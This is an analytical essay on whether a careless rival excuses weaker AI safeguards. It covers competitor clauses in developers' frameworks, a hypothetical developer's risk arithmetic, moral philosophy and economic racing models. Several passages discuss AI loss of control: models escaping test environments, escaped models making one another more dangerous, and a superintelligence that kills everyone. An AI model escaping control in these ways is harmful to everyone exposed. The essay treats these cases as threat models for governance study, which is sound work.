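### Clauses about competitors

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found such provisions at six companies.

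| Company | What its framework said in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It might lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
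| Meta | A model was "critical" only if the harmful scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to available tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | It looked for material help beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Anthropic and OpenAI plainly allowed themselves to weaken their protections in response to a rival, whereas Microsoft and Amazon only compared a model with what people could already use, which is a sensible way to find out whether the model is dangerous at all. The brief includes the latter two provisions because "existing tools" might cover a competitor's model. Meta's wording has the odd result that if two companies had each released a model that could help with the same attack, neither model would be critical, because the attack could still happen with the other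 one.

OpenAI's clause has the strictest conditions. Under *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risk had changed, and it would publicly announce any adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective" than the rival's. These April 2025 terms may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

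Anthropic has already replaced the clause in the table, which dates from October 2024. That clause was broader than the one in its first policy, from 2023, which contemplated loosening restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, both have an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The appendix mostly concerns "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

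If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is careful, it promises to match or exceed their protection, and to delay if necessary. It makes no promise to delay in a case like Larkfield's, where a close competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Some of its protections, such as those against misuse for known chemical and biological weapons, don't depend on competitors.

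A comparison with competitors can also increase what a developer owes. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better and Anthropic could copy it at a similar cost. If Larkfield made the same promise, it would have more to do when its rival discovered such a safeguard, even at 0.8%.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but he accepts that the company had let people think it was binding itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports another reason for the change. Under the old policy, crossing a capability threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

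Clauses like these affect what counts as meeting a safety standard. If Larkfield's published framework let it raise its limit to 4.9% because the rival was at 5%, Larkfield could drop most of its safeguards and still say it had complied. That might be true under SB 53, which mainly enforces a developer's own framework.

### What Larkfield's safeguards still achieve

The value of programme A depends on what would cause the incident. Suppose only a deliberate attack could cause it, and attackers always choose the model with the weakest safeguards. They would use the rival's model and have a 5% chance of succeeding each year, whatever Larkfield did. Neither programme A nor changing the free setting would help anyone. Larkfield could let its own risk rise to 5% without making anyone less safe.

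Now suppose the incident is an accident, such as a model escaping from a test environment, and accidents at the two companies are independent. The chance that neither company has an accident in a given year is 99.2% of 95%, or 94.24%, so the chance of at least one is 5.76%.

| Larkfield's yearly chance | Total if attackers use the weakest model | Total if accidents are independent |
|---|---|---|
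| 0.8%, as today | 5% | 5.76% |
| 0.5%, with programme A | 5% | 5.48% |
| 5%, matching the rival | 5% | 9.75% |

If accidents are independent, a rival's weaker safeguards give Larkfield almost no excuse to weaken its own. Matching them would raise the total risk by about four percentage points, adding $4 billion a year in expected loss, compared with $4.2 billion if Larkfield were the only developer.

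Programme A also keeps nearly all its value. It removes $285 million of expected loss instead of $300 million, because in 5% of years the rival would have caused an incident anyway. The rival's yearly chance of an incident would have to exceed one in three before A was no longer worth its cost. Even this calculation favours the directors' position, because it counts two incidents in the same year as one. If each incident did separate damage, A would remove the full $300 million however dangerous the rival was.

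Many dangers fall between these cases. Some of the attackers Programme A stops might give up, while others might move to the rival's model. If a third of the danger A prevents moved to the rival, A would still remove $200 million of expected loss, which is what it costs, so Larkfield's directors could refuse it on this ground only if more than a third would move. The $1 million filter would remove $100 million of expected loss if no danger moved, so it would be worth buying unless more than 99% did. A rival's weak safeguards may therefore excuse Larkfield from an expensive precaution but not from a cheap one.

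Developers use similar methods, so their models might share a hidden flaw that would make them fail in the same circumstances. Repairing Larkfield's model would then do little while the rival's still had the flaw, but Larkfield could tell the rival how to repair it. If that reduced the rival's chance from 5% to 4%, the combined chance would fall by about one percentage point, more than three times the reduction from programme A.

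A developer's marginal risk is a poor guide to the total risk. Suppose several developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligent system, and the first such system has a 90% chance of killing everyone. With one developer, the chance of extinction is 72%. A second raises it to 86.4%, and a third to about 89.3%. If any one of the three withdrew, the total would fall by less than three percentage points. Each could truthfully call its marginal risk small, even though together they would probably kill everyone.

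### What a developer would have to know

Larkfield can rely on the rival's weakness only if it knows that the rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, and that lowering Larkfield's safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish any of this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it was still determining whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. A competitor's model is harder to assess, because published results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests.

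Safeguards are even harder to compare. A company may keep some of them secret, and an outsider who watches a model's behaviour may not detect protections applied during training. Companies have occasionally tested one another's models, which helps. But OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it increasingly made important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. If so, it would struggle to get the confirmation its own clause requires before it lowers a safeguard.

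Larkfield could also save money if its engineers overestimate the rival's model or underestimate its safeguards. Directors who would demand strong evidence before buying programme A may therefore accept much weaker evidence for skipping it.

Even if Larkfield knew everything about the rival's model, the argument would still depend on how attackers behave. They would first have to know that the rival's model can help them. A terrorist might know only Larkfield's model because it is more famous, or might not realise that any model could help until Larkfield's did.

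Attackers must also be able to switch easily. Williams and colleagues think they usually can, but someone who downloads a model may need powerful computers and the skill to run it. Finally, attackers must gain nothing from using both models. A gang might find a weakness in a power grid with Larkfield's model and write the attack with the rival's. Larkfield's filter could then stop the gang even though the rival had no filter. The brief rates the first two conditions as questionable and this one as unlikely to hold. Those ratings are judgements, but they make it hard to assume that all the danger would move to the rival's model.

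The harm from accidents depends on how many people use each unsafe model. If a model sometimes gives harmful health advice, a second careless model gives more of it to more people. The directors' argument is weaker for loss of control. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping, the chance of an escape is nearly double that of one model alone, and the brief adds the more speculative possibility that escaped models could make one another more dangerous. How far a rival's weaker safeguards excuse weaker ones at Larkfield therefore has to be assessed separately for each danger. For example, a rival's lack of a filter for biological weapons gives Larkfield no reason to guard its test environment less carefully.

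### How a relative standard drifts

Larkfield's decision may be harmless by itself and still contribute to a bad industry standard. Williams and colleagues describe one way this could happen, a race to the bottom in which one careless developer sets the baseline and others lower their safeguards to keep up. If nine developers each have a 0.8% yearly risk of an accident and a tenth has a 5% risk, the chance of at least one accident in a year is about 12%, assuming accidents are independent. If the nine each let their risk rise to 4.9%, the chance is about 40%. All nine would still be more protective than the rival, so requiring only that would prevent very little.

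OpenAI's ban on meaningful increases in overall risk is a better protection, because a jump from 0.8% to 4.9% would clearly violate it. But developers could make the same change gradually. An increase of 0.1 percentage points might look too small to count, and 41 such increases would bring Larkfield to 4.9%. Ten developers doing this at once would raise the total about ten times as fast. The brief calls this the "boiling frog" problem, after the frog that supposedly doesn't notice its water slowly heating. The industry's total risk could climb undetected in this way, as Ziosi and colleagues warned.

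A fixed baseline would prevent much of this drift. Anthropic uses one in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which depends on whether a model could replace rare experts whom a team with only the best models of 2023 would need. A careless release in 2026 doesn't change that comparison. Larkfield could likewise keep measuring each increase from its original 0.8% rather than from the latest level.

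Older industries seldom use a careless competitor as the baseline for safety. As Williams and colleagues observe, an airline would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because another airline had killed more passengers. European transport also uses comparison, but in a way that raises standards, by requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears to let a developer compare its model with openly available ones when deciding how well to protect it against theft. According to the brief, it is less clear whether developers may use competitors as a baseline for other safeguards.

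### Whether it matters that someone else would do it

Critics of marginal risk compare AI developers to careless virus laboratories. If a laboratory had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, its managers couldn't defend themselves by pointing to another laboratory that was just as careless. The comparison is a good reply when accidents are independent, because each careless laboratory makes a pandemic more likely. It is less helpful when attackers would otherwise use a rival's model, since Larkfield's safeguards would then make no difference to the victims.

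Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits come to a village where a hundred people are each eating a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit took one villager's whole lunch, each would obviously do harm. Instead, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, so the bowls end up empty even though no villager notices the loss of any single bean.

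Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even if nobody could perceive that share. The same reasoning applies to a developer that raises the yearly chance of harm by 0.1 percentage points. It adds $100 million a year in expected loss, even though the total is already in the billions. But in Glover's example, each bean a bandit takes makes a small difference. The example is less helpful if another bandit would have taken the same bean, and Larkfield's directors may be in that position with attackers who always find the weakest model.

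Derek Parfit discussed such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither person changed whether he died, but it is hard to believe that neither did wrong. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act by itself makes nobody worse off.

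Larkfield and its rival could be like the two shooters. If both offer an unfiltered model that can plan an attack on a power grid, neither can protect the grid by adding a filter on its own, but they could protect it if both added one. Under Parfit's principle, each may be acting wrongly. Under Meta's wording in October 2025, neither model might have counted as critical, because a test based only on the difference each model makes can miss the harm they make possible together.

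However, Parfit didn't think people should make sacrifices that achieve nothing. In another of his cases, four people are enough to carry out a rescue, so a fifth should go and save someone elsewhere instead of joining them. If Larkfield could be certain that all the danger programme A prevents would move to the rival, spending $200 million on A would be a waste, and it would be better to spend the money on something that helped, such as persuading the rival to install the same protection. This is a reason to spend the money differently, and the directors would need another argument to justify keeping it.

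Courts deal with joint harm too. Williams and colleagues give the example of a man who works in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can say that the man would have developed cancer even without exposure in its mine. If courts accepted this from every owner, nobody would be liable, so some jurisdictions allow the victim to recover damages without proving that any one owner's precautions would have saved him. The third *Restatement* similarly counts two acts as causes if either alone would have been enough to cause the harm at the time.

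This could weaken Larkfield's defence under the ordinary rule on causation, which requires victims to show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm. The comparison is closest if attackers used both models. If they used only Larkfield's, its lawyers could argue that a filter would just have sent them to the rival, and a court would have to decide whether that mattered. Larkfield would probably be in a weaker position if it had installed the filter and later removed it to match the rival, because it couldn't easily claim that it hadn't foreseen the danger.

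### Fair shares when others do less

The directors could stop claiming that A makes no difference and complain instead that it is unfair. Larkfield has reduced its risk to 0.8% while its rival's has stayed at 5%, yet critics want Larkfield to do more.

Liam Murphy, a legal and political philosopher, defends a principle that supports part of this complaint. He argues that helping others is a shared project, and that no one has to sacrifice more than they would have to if everyone did their part. Singer thinks that a donor who has given her £5 share to the refugees should give more if others refuse. Murphy would let her stop at £5, because she shouldn't have to do the others' share as well as her own.

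Critics answer with a case in which two children are drowning in a pond and two adults are standing beside it. One adult walks away. The other has saved one child and could save the second just as easily. It seems monstrous for her to leave on the grounds that she has done her share. Murphy's limit is more plausible for large and continuing sacrifices, but even then it only means that other people's failures don't increase what someone owes.

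Rivals' failure to meet their safety obligations doesn't necessarily reduce Larkfield's. If nine people refuse to give £5 each, the tenth still owes £5 unless her contribution is now useless, as it might be if the money was for a bridge that would cost at least £50. According to Williams and colleagues, Google DeepMind made a similar point in its September 2025 framework, saying that the social value of some safeguards is much lower unless the whole industry adopts them. Protecting a model against theft might be an example, if thieves can steal an equally good one from a rival. But a filter that keeps Larkfield's own users from causing harm is usually worth something even if rivals don't have one.

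Murphy's principle is also about helping people, so it applies to only some of Larkfield's options. Suppose Larkfield could cut the rival's chance from 5% to 4% by spending $50 million a year to adapt its own safeguards to the rival's model. This would remove about $1 billion of expected loss, so it would be a very good use of money, but Larkfield could fairly say that making the rival's model safe is the rival's job. It can't say that about programme A, which reduces the danger from Larkfield's own model.

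Suppose a neighbour builds a second dam above Sam's village, with a 5% chance of bursting and flooding everyone. Sam may object if the villagers ask him to repair it. But his own $500 valve still saves lives in every year when the neighbour's dam holds, and the villagers have done nothing to lose their claim to it. Sam's complaint about unfairness is against his neighbour, just as Larkfield's is against its rival, or against legislators who let the rival continue. The people in danger shouldn't be less safe because of that unfairness.

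### What competition excuses

Businesses often treat each other in ways that would be unkind between neighbours. A company may cut its prices, hire away a competitor's best engineers and drive it into bankruptcy. The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that such conduct is acceptable because competition normally benefits people other than the competitors. Customers get better products at lower prices, so managers needn't protect their competitors' interests as they would a friend's.

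Heath's justification also limits what competition excuses. Markets don't produce these benefits when companies profit from market failures, for instance by misleading customers or polluting a river that other people use. He thinks managers shouldn't exploit such failures even where the law permits it. A factory that saves money by polluting makes people downstream pay part of its costs, and it doesn't serve its customers any better than a clean factory does.

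A catastrophic risk is like pollution, because most of the people who would suffer from Larkfield's incident aren't its customers and get no discount for bearing the risk. On Heath's approach, Larkfield is allowed to compete by releasing a better model first, or by offering the same model at a lower price because its engineers are more efficient. It is not allowed to fund a price cut of $200 million a year by leaving the public with $300 million of expected loss. If the rival is already doing so, its advantage is unfair, but that doesn't permit Larkfield to do the same.

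This is demanding if careful companies lose business to less careful rivals. Larkfield's managers might reply that an honest company can't clean the river after it has gone bankrupt. The strength of that reply depends on how much safety costs a company, and Williams and colleagues mention several ways it can pay. Customers and talented staff may prefer a developer with a good safety record, and a company that starts early may find later regulation easier to meet. Competition is a weak excuse if Larkfield would only earn less, but if it would have to close, its directors have to consider what would happen to its customers.

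### Taking part to improve the odds

Many people who work for AI developers defend their work on the grounds that the world is better off with a careful developer among the leaders than without one, not that their work adds only a little risk. Dario Amodei makes this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies can adopt published safety methods, and responsible practices attract staff, which gives competitors a reason to copy them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice brought them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it.

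To test this defence, assume first that nobody would use the rival's model instead if Larkfield withdrew. The total chance of an accident would then be 5% without Larkfield and 5.76% with it, if accidents are independent. To offset the risk it adds, Larkfield would have to influence the rival enough to lower the rival's chance to about 4.2%. If Larkfield's own chance were also 5%, the rival's would have to fall to zero. The defence therefore gives a developer a reason to be much safer than its rivals, but does not justify copying them.

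The defence is stronger if Larkfield's customers would otherwise use the rival. Suppose the two companies have the same number of customers and the danger from each model is proportional to how much it is used. If all of Larkfield's customers moved, the rival's chance of causing harm would double to 10%. Larkfield would then make people safer by staying in business, even if it never influenced the rival.

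That gives its directors a serious argument against some precautions. Suppose programme A slows the model down, and a tenth of Larkfield's customers leave for the rival. A cuts Larkfield's chance to 0.5%, and the drop in use lowers it further to 0.45%. The rival's chance would rise to 5.5%. The two add up to 5.95%, compared with 5.8% today, so A would have made people less safe. This would happen whenever Larkfield lost more than about one customer in fifteen to the rival.

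Larkfield's limit has little to do with this. If A cut its chance from 1.2% to 0.9%, the break-even point would be about one customer in fourteen. The argument also doesn't cover precautions that customers wouldn't notice, such as the free setting or the filter. For programme A, Larkfield would need evidence that customers would leave, and would have to consider whether it could keep them by absorbing the cost.

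Anthropic uses a similar argument to explain why some of its safety commitments are now conditional. It says that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

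In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic's participation pushes competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate. If Larkfield's presence raised the rival's chance from 5% to 6%, the combined chance would be about 6.8%. Amodei accepts that leading the field accelerates it, and that a company can influence others without leading, though less powerfully. His evidence about recruits comes from his own experience and doesn't measure how much safer other companies became. Neither writer shows whether the effect on safety or the effect on speed is larger. Economic models of racing are attempts to make this question precise.

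Recent events suggest that leading developers can be more cautious than the argument implies. OpenAI says its pause in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost", but it went ahead without knowing what standards its rivals followed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the company had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, although no safety incident had forced it to. Amodei said the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

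These delays were short and made by leading companies, so they don't show that a weaker company could survive a long one. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future models, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. A developer may therefore be able to take some useful precautions alone, but not all those it would support for everyone.

A common rule would remove much of the directors' difficulty. If the rival also had to run something like programme A, Larkfield's customers would have less reason to leave, and the rival's own risk would fall. Sofi reports that GovAI inferred from Anthropic's reasoning that, if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push for stronger regulation. GovAI thought Anthropic's efforts had fallen short of this. Amodei has since outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on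 the pace of development, and OpenAI has called for shared standards. Larkfield's directors would be inconsistent if they told the public that a careless rival prevents them from running programme A while their lobbyists opposed a law requiring both companies to run it.

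## What economic models say about spending and speed in a race

A law binding both Larkfield and its rival would have to set how much each must spend on safety, or how fast each may develop new models. Economists have tried to work out both. The simplest case is a society with no rivals, which only has to decide how much safety is worth buying.

### How much a single decision-maker would spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, models everyone alive as one person who divides her income between consumption and safety for ten years. AI may then kill everyone, and if it doesn't, the danger is over. Spending on safety lowers the chance of extinction but cannot eliminate it. She gives no weight to later generations.

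She should spend until another dollar of safety does her no more good than another dollar of consumption. If *s* is the share of her income that goes to safety, this condition becomes:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The formula multiplies effectiveness by the risk and by the value of life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the product is 0.018, so an average American should spend nearly 2% of their income on reducing the risk.

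Jones considers those figures cautious. In his baseline, safety spending could remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The best level of spending varies a lot with the assumptions.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
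| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with figures drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

Optimal spending is zero when the risk is too small or too hard to reduce for even the first dollar to be worth spending. With Jones's other baseline figures, his approximation gives zero spending when the initial risk is below about 0.33%. If each dollar removed 50% more risk, that cutoff would fall to about 0.22%. A society facing a risk of 0.3% should therefore spend nothing in the first case and something in the second. As with programmes A and B, the stopping point depends on what safety work can achieve, not on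 a risk limit fixed in advance.

Jones doesn't specify who should pay. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest much more, but doubts that governments will, because each can wait for others to pay for a benefit that everyone shares. She tests this with asteroid defence. By her rough calculation, the United States spends as if an American life were worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the figure Jones's method implies. Other countries outside Europe spend almost nothing.

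Chevalier suggests that spending may be low because people don't regard extinction as equal to the sum of the individual deaths, or because they find very small probabilities hard to judge. Low spending could therefore mean that Jones's benchmark is too high or that governments are neglecting a duty, and the amount they spend can't show which.

### Safety as a share of the budget

Proposals for companies usually concern research budgets rather than national income. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors have proposed that a third of AI research budgets go to safety.

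It is hard to say how far developers are from that, because reliable figures for their total safety spending are scarce. OpenAI estimates that monitoring added 20% to the computing used by the monitored work, but monitoring is only one kind of safeguard. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times column, gives an estimate of just over $100 million for worldwide safety spending in the previous year. The column compares this with 1% of US GDP, about $300 billion, roughly 3,000 times as much. But the estimate comes from grant databases, so it probably leaves out most of what developers spend on their own staff and computers.

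A budget share is also an odd measure of what a developer owes. Suppose Larkfield spends $700 million of its $3 billion research budget on safety. A one-third rule would require it to spend another $300 million. If it bought programme A for $200 million, it would still have to spend the remaining $100 million, even if nothing better than programme B was left. A careless developer with the same budget would owe the same $1 billion, although its money could prevent far more harm.

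Such a rule is easier to audit than a risk limit because the auditor does not need to know the probability of a catastrophe. However, it would give developers a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety work.

### Racing and pacing

A developer that slows down may lose customers to rivals without making anyone safer. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow down anyway.

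Each firm can develop its AI at any speed from zero up to a maximum. In this model, the "safety threshold" is the most advanced level of AI that existing safety research and institutions can handle, which is different from Larkfield's 1% limit. The threshold rises at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. While both firms are at or below it, there is no risk of disaster. When the leading firm is above it, both firms are in danger, and the danger may grow as the leader gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

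The two most important patterns are racing, in which both firms always develop at full speed, and pacing, in which they advance together at the same rate as the threshold. Either pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm could gain by changing its plan while the other kept to its own.

Whether a pattern is an equilibrium depends on how dangerous racing is compared with how profitable it is. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own progress and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. *λ* is the danger of racing, expressed as a single constant rate.

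| Danger of racing | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| *λ* between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| *λ* above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not racing |

Racing adds 1 − *g* to a firm's speed. If both firms race, the rival's progress offsets part of each firm's gain, so each firm's profit grows faster by only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If the danger is smaller than that, both firms prefer the race. A firm that slows down alone loses more, (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival keeps racing. If the danger exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, a firm in the lead would do better to slow down for a while, even against a rival that never does.

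The middle case is the most frustrating for the firms because both would prefer to pace together, but each races if it expects the other to race. In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. Two firms level with the threshold would each earn 0.40 per unit of their initial profit by pacing together and about 0.345 by racing. A firm that gave up a small lead by slowing down while the other raced would earn only about 0.340.

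Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If *g* rose from one half to nine tenths, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms could no longer sustain a race at the same danger of 0.9. Safety research therefore also reduces what a firm gives up by waiting for it.

### What rivals can't see

Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a firm might appear to be pacing while secretly racing. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a delay before a firm's new capabilities become visible and start to affect profits and risk. A firm that cheats can build a lead during the delay and keep it even if its rival then starts racing too.

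With the same figures and a constant danger of 0.9, the firms can keep pacing only if the delay is too short for a firm that cheats to raise its profit by more than about 84% before its rival's response takes effect. If the delay is longer, a firm gains by cheating. Above the upper cutoff, the firms can keep pacing however long the delay is. Below the lower cutoff, they won't pace even if they can see everything, because both prefer to race.

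This gives developers in the middle case a selfish reason to let outsiders watch their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an evaluator such as METR inside the company would shorten the delay and make a promise to pace more believable.

### A threshold with nothing beyond it

The model doesn't support Larkfield's directors, because it assumes that a firm at or below the threshold poses no risk. Firms that pace themselves advance exactly as fast as the threshold and never go slower, since going slower would not make them any safer. Larkfield's situation can't arise in the model, because a firm that has met the standard has no residual risk for programme A to remove.

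The firms in the model also can't speed up safety research by paying for it. If they could, or if some danger remained below the threshold, the best plan might change. Two firms could pause until they were a little below the threshold and then advance at the same rate as before. That safety margin would delay them just once, so even firms that cared only about profit might choose it if the remaining danger were large enough. Fudenberg and Koh designed their model to study speed, and it isn't evidence that a developer should stop improving safety once it meets a standard.

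### The value of a month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) drops the assumption that risk is zero below some level. In its model, three laboratories each set aside 5% of their computing power for safety research and choose how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers. The model covers "takeoff", the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If each laboratory puts half its computing power into capability research, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

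A laboratory that arrives a month later learns more about safety before it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each level with a model that could fail. Gan calls the net reduction in danger the value of a month. At the racing speed, the extra knowledge removes 10.8% and the extra exposure adds 2.6%, for a net reduction of about 8.3% (calculated before rounding). These percentages measure hazard added up over the whole period, not percentage points of probability. If all three laboratories arrived a month later, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

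If all three slow down together, none loses ground to the others, and the only cost in the model is that they receive their future profits later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, each month of delay lowers the present value of those profits by 0.25%. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would therefore keep slowing down until another month's delay was worth only 0.25%.

A laboratory that slows down alone loses another 2.5% of its value a month, for a total of 2.75%, because a rival becomes more likely to win the commercial prize for leading the market. It also makes only its own model safer, and that model accounts for a third of the danger, so the laboratory gets a third of the benefit of a joint delay. It will therefore wait only if a month of joint delay would be worth at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3% of its value. That is 33 times the benefit the laboratories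 would require under a common rule.

| Scenario | Share of computing for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 75% |
| Three race with 25% for safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| One slows down and two race | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule, no maximum delay | 0.06% | 6% |

Under a common rule with no maximum delay, the takeoff period would last 69 months. Almost all capability research would stop at first, but computing power doubles every six months in the model, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount.

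### Why more safety can mean more speed

When the safety share rises from 5% to 25%, the laboratories race harder, raising capability research from 50% of their computing to 75%, which leaves none for customers. Risk still falls from 75% to 53.6%, but the same safety share under a common rule would reduce it to 4.1%.

The effect of a required safety share depends on whether the law measures it against all research or all computing. At the start, safety gets 5% of computing and capability research gets 50%, so safety is one eleventh of all research. After the change, it is a quarter. That would still break a rule requiring a third, and under such a rule a laboratory that moved computing from customers to capability research would also have to add safety research. A rule that set safety at 25% of all computing would not require that addition.

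Larkfield could use up its own safety gains in the same way. Suppose programme A lowers the chance to 0.5%, and Larkfield then skips some testing to release its next model sooner. If the chance rises back to 0.8%, Larkfield still meets its 1% limit, but the public loses the benefit of a $200 million programme. The British rule against giving up safety already achieved would make this hard to justify.

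### What one laboratory can achieve

When one laboratory slows almost to a halt, the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Gan emphasises that this is only 27% of the reduction that would follow if the same restraint bound every laboratory, but 18 percentage points is still a large benefit from one company's decision.

Most of that benefit doesn't depend on the rivals. If they had carried on as before, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%. The rest comes from the rivals slowing down too, from 50% research to 35%. They slow down because the prize is large compared with what each company would be worth without it. If the prize were small enough, they could speed up instead, so a laboratory can't count on its rivals to follow its example.

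### How much to trust the numbers

Gan's figures come from modelling assumptions, not measurements of real laboratories. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that laboratories would choose the model's assumed 50% research share. The 8.3% follows from those choices. With an initial risk of 25%, a racing laboratory would wait a month even if the delay were worth only 1.7%, and a common rule would cut the risk to 3.8%.

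The scenario no longer holds if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, because the laboratories would then race past the assumed 50% even without a prize for leading. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10% for AI catastrophe. These surveys don't cover a rapid takeoff in particular, so they don't refute the 75%, but they show how much Gan's numbers depend on an unusually dangerous scenario.

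The models' exact figures are less certain than their conclusion that a laboratory acting alone needs a larger safety gain to justify each month of delay than the group would under a common rule. The lone laboratory bears the full loss from its delay, may lose the prize, and reduces only part of the danger. The argument that delay makes people safer also assumes that safety research progresses in the meantime. If it didn't, slowing down would only lengthen the time that people spent in danger.

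### Minimum standards that backfire

Even a rule on safety itself can backfire if it covers only some of the companies involved. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The developer does its safety work first, and the specialist then adds more. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

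Suppose Larkfield supplies a company that makes hospital software, and the two split the revenue equally. In the paper's simplest example, revenue equals the product's safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the product's safety level is 0.5.

A regulator now requires the software company to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.38, which is well below the product's current level. Larkfield can now stop its safety work, because the software company must reach 0.38 whether Larkfield helps or not. Larkfield saves more in costs than it loses in revenue, and the finished product ends up less safe than it was before the regulation.

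| Rule | Safety after Larkfield's work | Safety of the product | Larkfield's profit | Software company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Software company must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Larkfield must reach 0.5 and the software company 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard has this effect however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They also prove that raising both companies' safety slightly above what they would choose for themselves makes both better off. In the last row of the table, the stronger rule doubles the product's safety and raises both profits. Each company wanted the other to do more, but neither could rely on the other's promise. The law makes the promise reliable, which may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

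The second result is less encouraging for catastrophic risks. Both companies gain because their customers pay for safety, but most victims of Larkfield's incident would not be its customers. Developers might then have to be forced to accept a stronger standard that would cost them money. The first result shows why Larkfield's compliance can be a poor guide to its conduct. In the second row, it has broken no rule because none applies to it, yet it has made the product less safe.

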